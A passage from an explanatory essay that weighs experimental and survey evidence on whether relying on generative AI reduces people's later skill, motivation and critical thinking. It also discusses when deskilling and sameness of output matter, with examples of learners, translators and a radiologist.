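The first experiment's estimate of the effect is too high. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, which people with AI could solve by copying. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the AI group, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. The second experiment instead used a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Both differences were significant in the reading experiment, but it was the smallest, with 168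 people in the final analysis. The evidence that people solve fewer problems afterwards is therefore stronger than the evidence for the headline claim that they lose motivation.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they went on to solve 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this difference doesn't show that asking for hints protects them. Those who had access but didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that had no access. Access they didn't use can't have made them better at fractions, so the groups people sorted themselves into must have differed in ability or effort from the start. The first test had only three easy questions, too few to rule this out.

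The people without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. Someone who copied the AI's answers had practised much less, so she may have missed a chance to improve without getting any worse at fractions. To test this, researchers could add a group that spends the same 15 minutes on something unrelated. If this group did as badly as the AI users, the harm would lie in the missed practice. That would matter for a pupil who is learning fractions, but it may not matter for an accountant who learned them 20 years ago.

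Another experiment found a benefit. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had done a task with AI then answered questions about it without AI. They kept some of their advantage, and there was no sign of harm among either more or less educated participants. The paper doesn't describe this as learning. The questions were about the problem people had just worked on, so they may have remembered a good answer without learning how to find one.

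Both results are plausible, because AI can leave someone better informed about the current problem but less practised for later ones. None of these experiments followed people for more than a month, and all but one tested them within minutes, so they don't show whether the effects build up or fade over years of use.

### What people report about their own thinking

Surveys can cover ordinary work over longer periods. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task, and more when they had more confidence in their own.

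The survey doesn't show that trust in AI makes people think less, because people may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. The analysis controlled for the type of task, but two tasks of the same type, such as an email to a colleague and one to an angry client, can differ a great deal. The answers also depend on people noticing and remembering how hard they thought, and those who accept advice without thinking may be the least likely to notice.

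A fall in effort is also different from a loss of ability. Many respondents said that their effort had moved from producing material to checking it and fitting it to their needs. A lawyer who spends less time summarising documents and more time checking summaries may be thinking as hard as before. Only a test without the AI would show whether her ability has declined. Even a 15-minute randomised experiment is better evidence of whether AI causes harm than this survey, which is more useful for choosing which kinds of work to test.

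Lee and colleagues also warn against treating a loss of variety as a sign that people have stopped thinking. A writer may read the model's paragraph carefully, decide that she can't improve it and leave it unchanged. If a hundred writers do the same, their texts will be alike even though each writer thought about the paragraph.

### When the costs should change the choice

For a one-off task, neither effect matters much. A tenant who needs a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler loses nothing if a thousand other tenants send similar letters, and she may never have to write another.

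In a competition for originality, sameness harms the individual as well as the group. A judge who has already read two stories with the same twist will mark down the third, so a writer has good reason to start from her own plot and rework whatever she takes from the model. Outside such competitions, a publisher wants 20 different novels and a research funder wants teams to try different approaches, but each novelist or team may do best with the idea the model suggests most often. The publisher or funder therefore has to check for variety and reward it. Jo and Raghavan suggest that teachers, too, could give marks for originality and personal voice instead of restricting AI. Their pitch trial supports this, but their story trial suggests the effect may be small.

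Learners have the most to lose from relying on AI, because exercises are meant to improve what they can do afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor partly prevented this. A teacher who allows AI for homework should therefore judge its effect by testing students without it, preferably a few weeks later and on new problems, rather than by the quality of the homework.

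A good reply to the worry about lost skills is that people have always handed skills over to tools. Lee and colleagues recall that Socrates objected to writing, the abbot Trithemius to printing and teachers of arithmetic to calculators. A shopkeeper who uses a calculator has probably become slower at long division, but she has little reason to mind, because keeping up a skill takes time that she could spend on something else. Suppose a translator would need 30 hours of practice a year to stay fluent in the vocabulary of patents, which a model now handles well. If the model is unavailable two days a year and she has to work six extra hours on each of those days without the skill, she works 12 extra hours a year but saves the 30 hours of practice.

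The argument is sound when the tool is dependable, its failures are obvious and nothing else depends on the skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues answer that, for learners, something else often does depend on it. A calculator can add fractions, but a pupil who never understood them will struggle with algebra. For professionals, the problem is more often failures that nobody notices. The translator's calculation covers days when the model is down, but not days when it mistranslates a claim and she no longer knows enough to notice. Lee and colleagues quote Lisanne Bainbridge's point, made about automation long before language models, that if machines do the routine work and people handle only the exceptions, people lose the practice they need to handle them.

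This matters for reliance because a person's own skill makes her useful alongside an AI. The radiologist in the opening example could get 92 of 100 X-rays right by following her software on sharp images and her own judgment on blurred ones. If she stops reading scans for herself and her score on the 25 blurred images falls from 20 to 8, she can get at most 80 right with the software, the same as the software alone. Her hospital could ask her to read a random sample of images, with extra blurred ones, before she sees the software's output. That would keep her in practice, and her answers would reveal any decline in her skill early enough to correct it.
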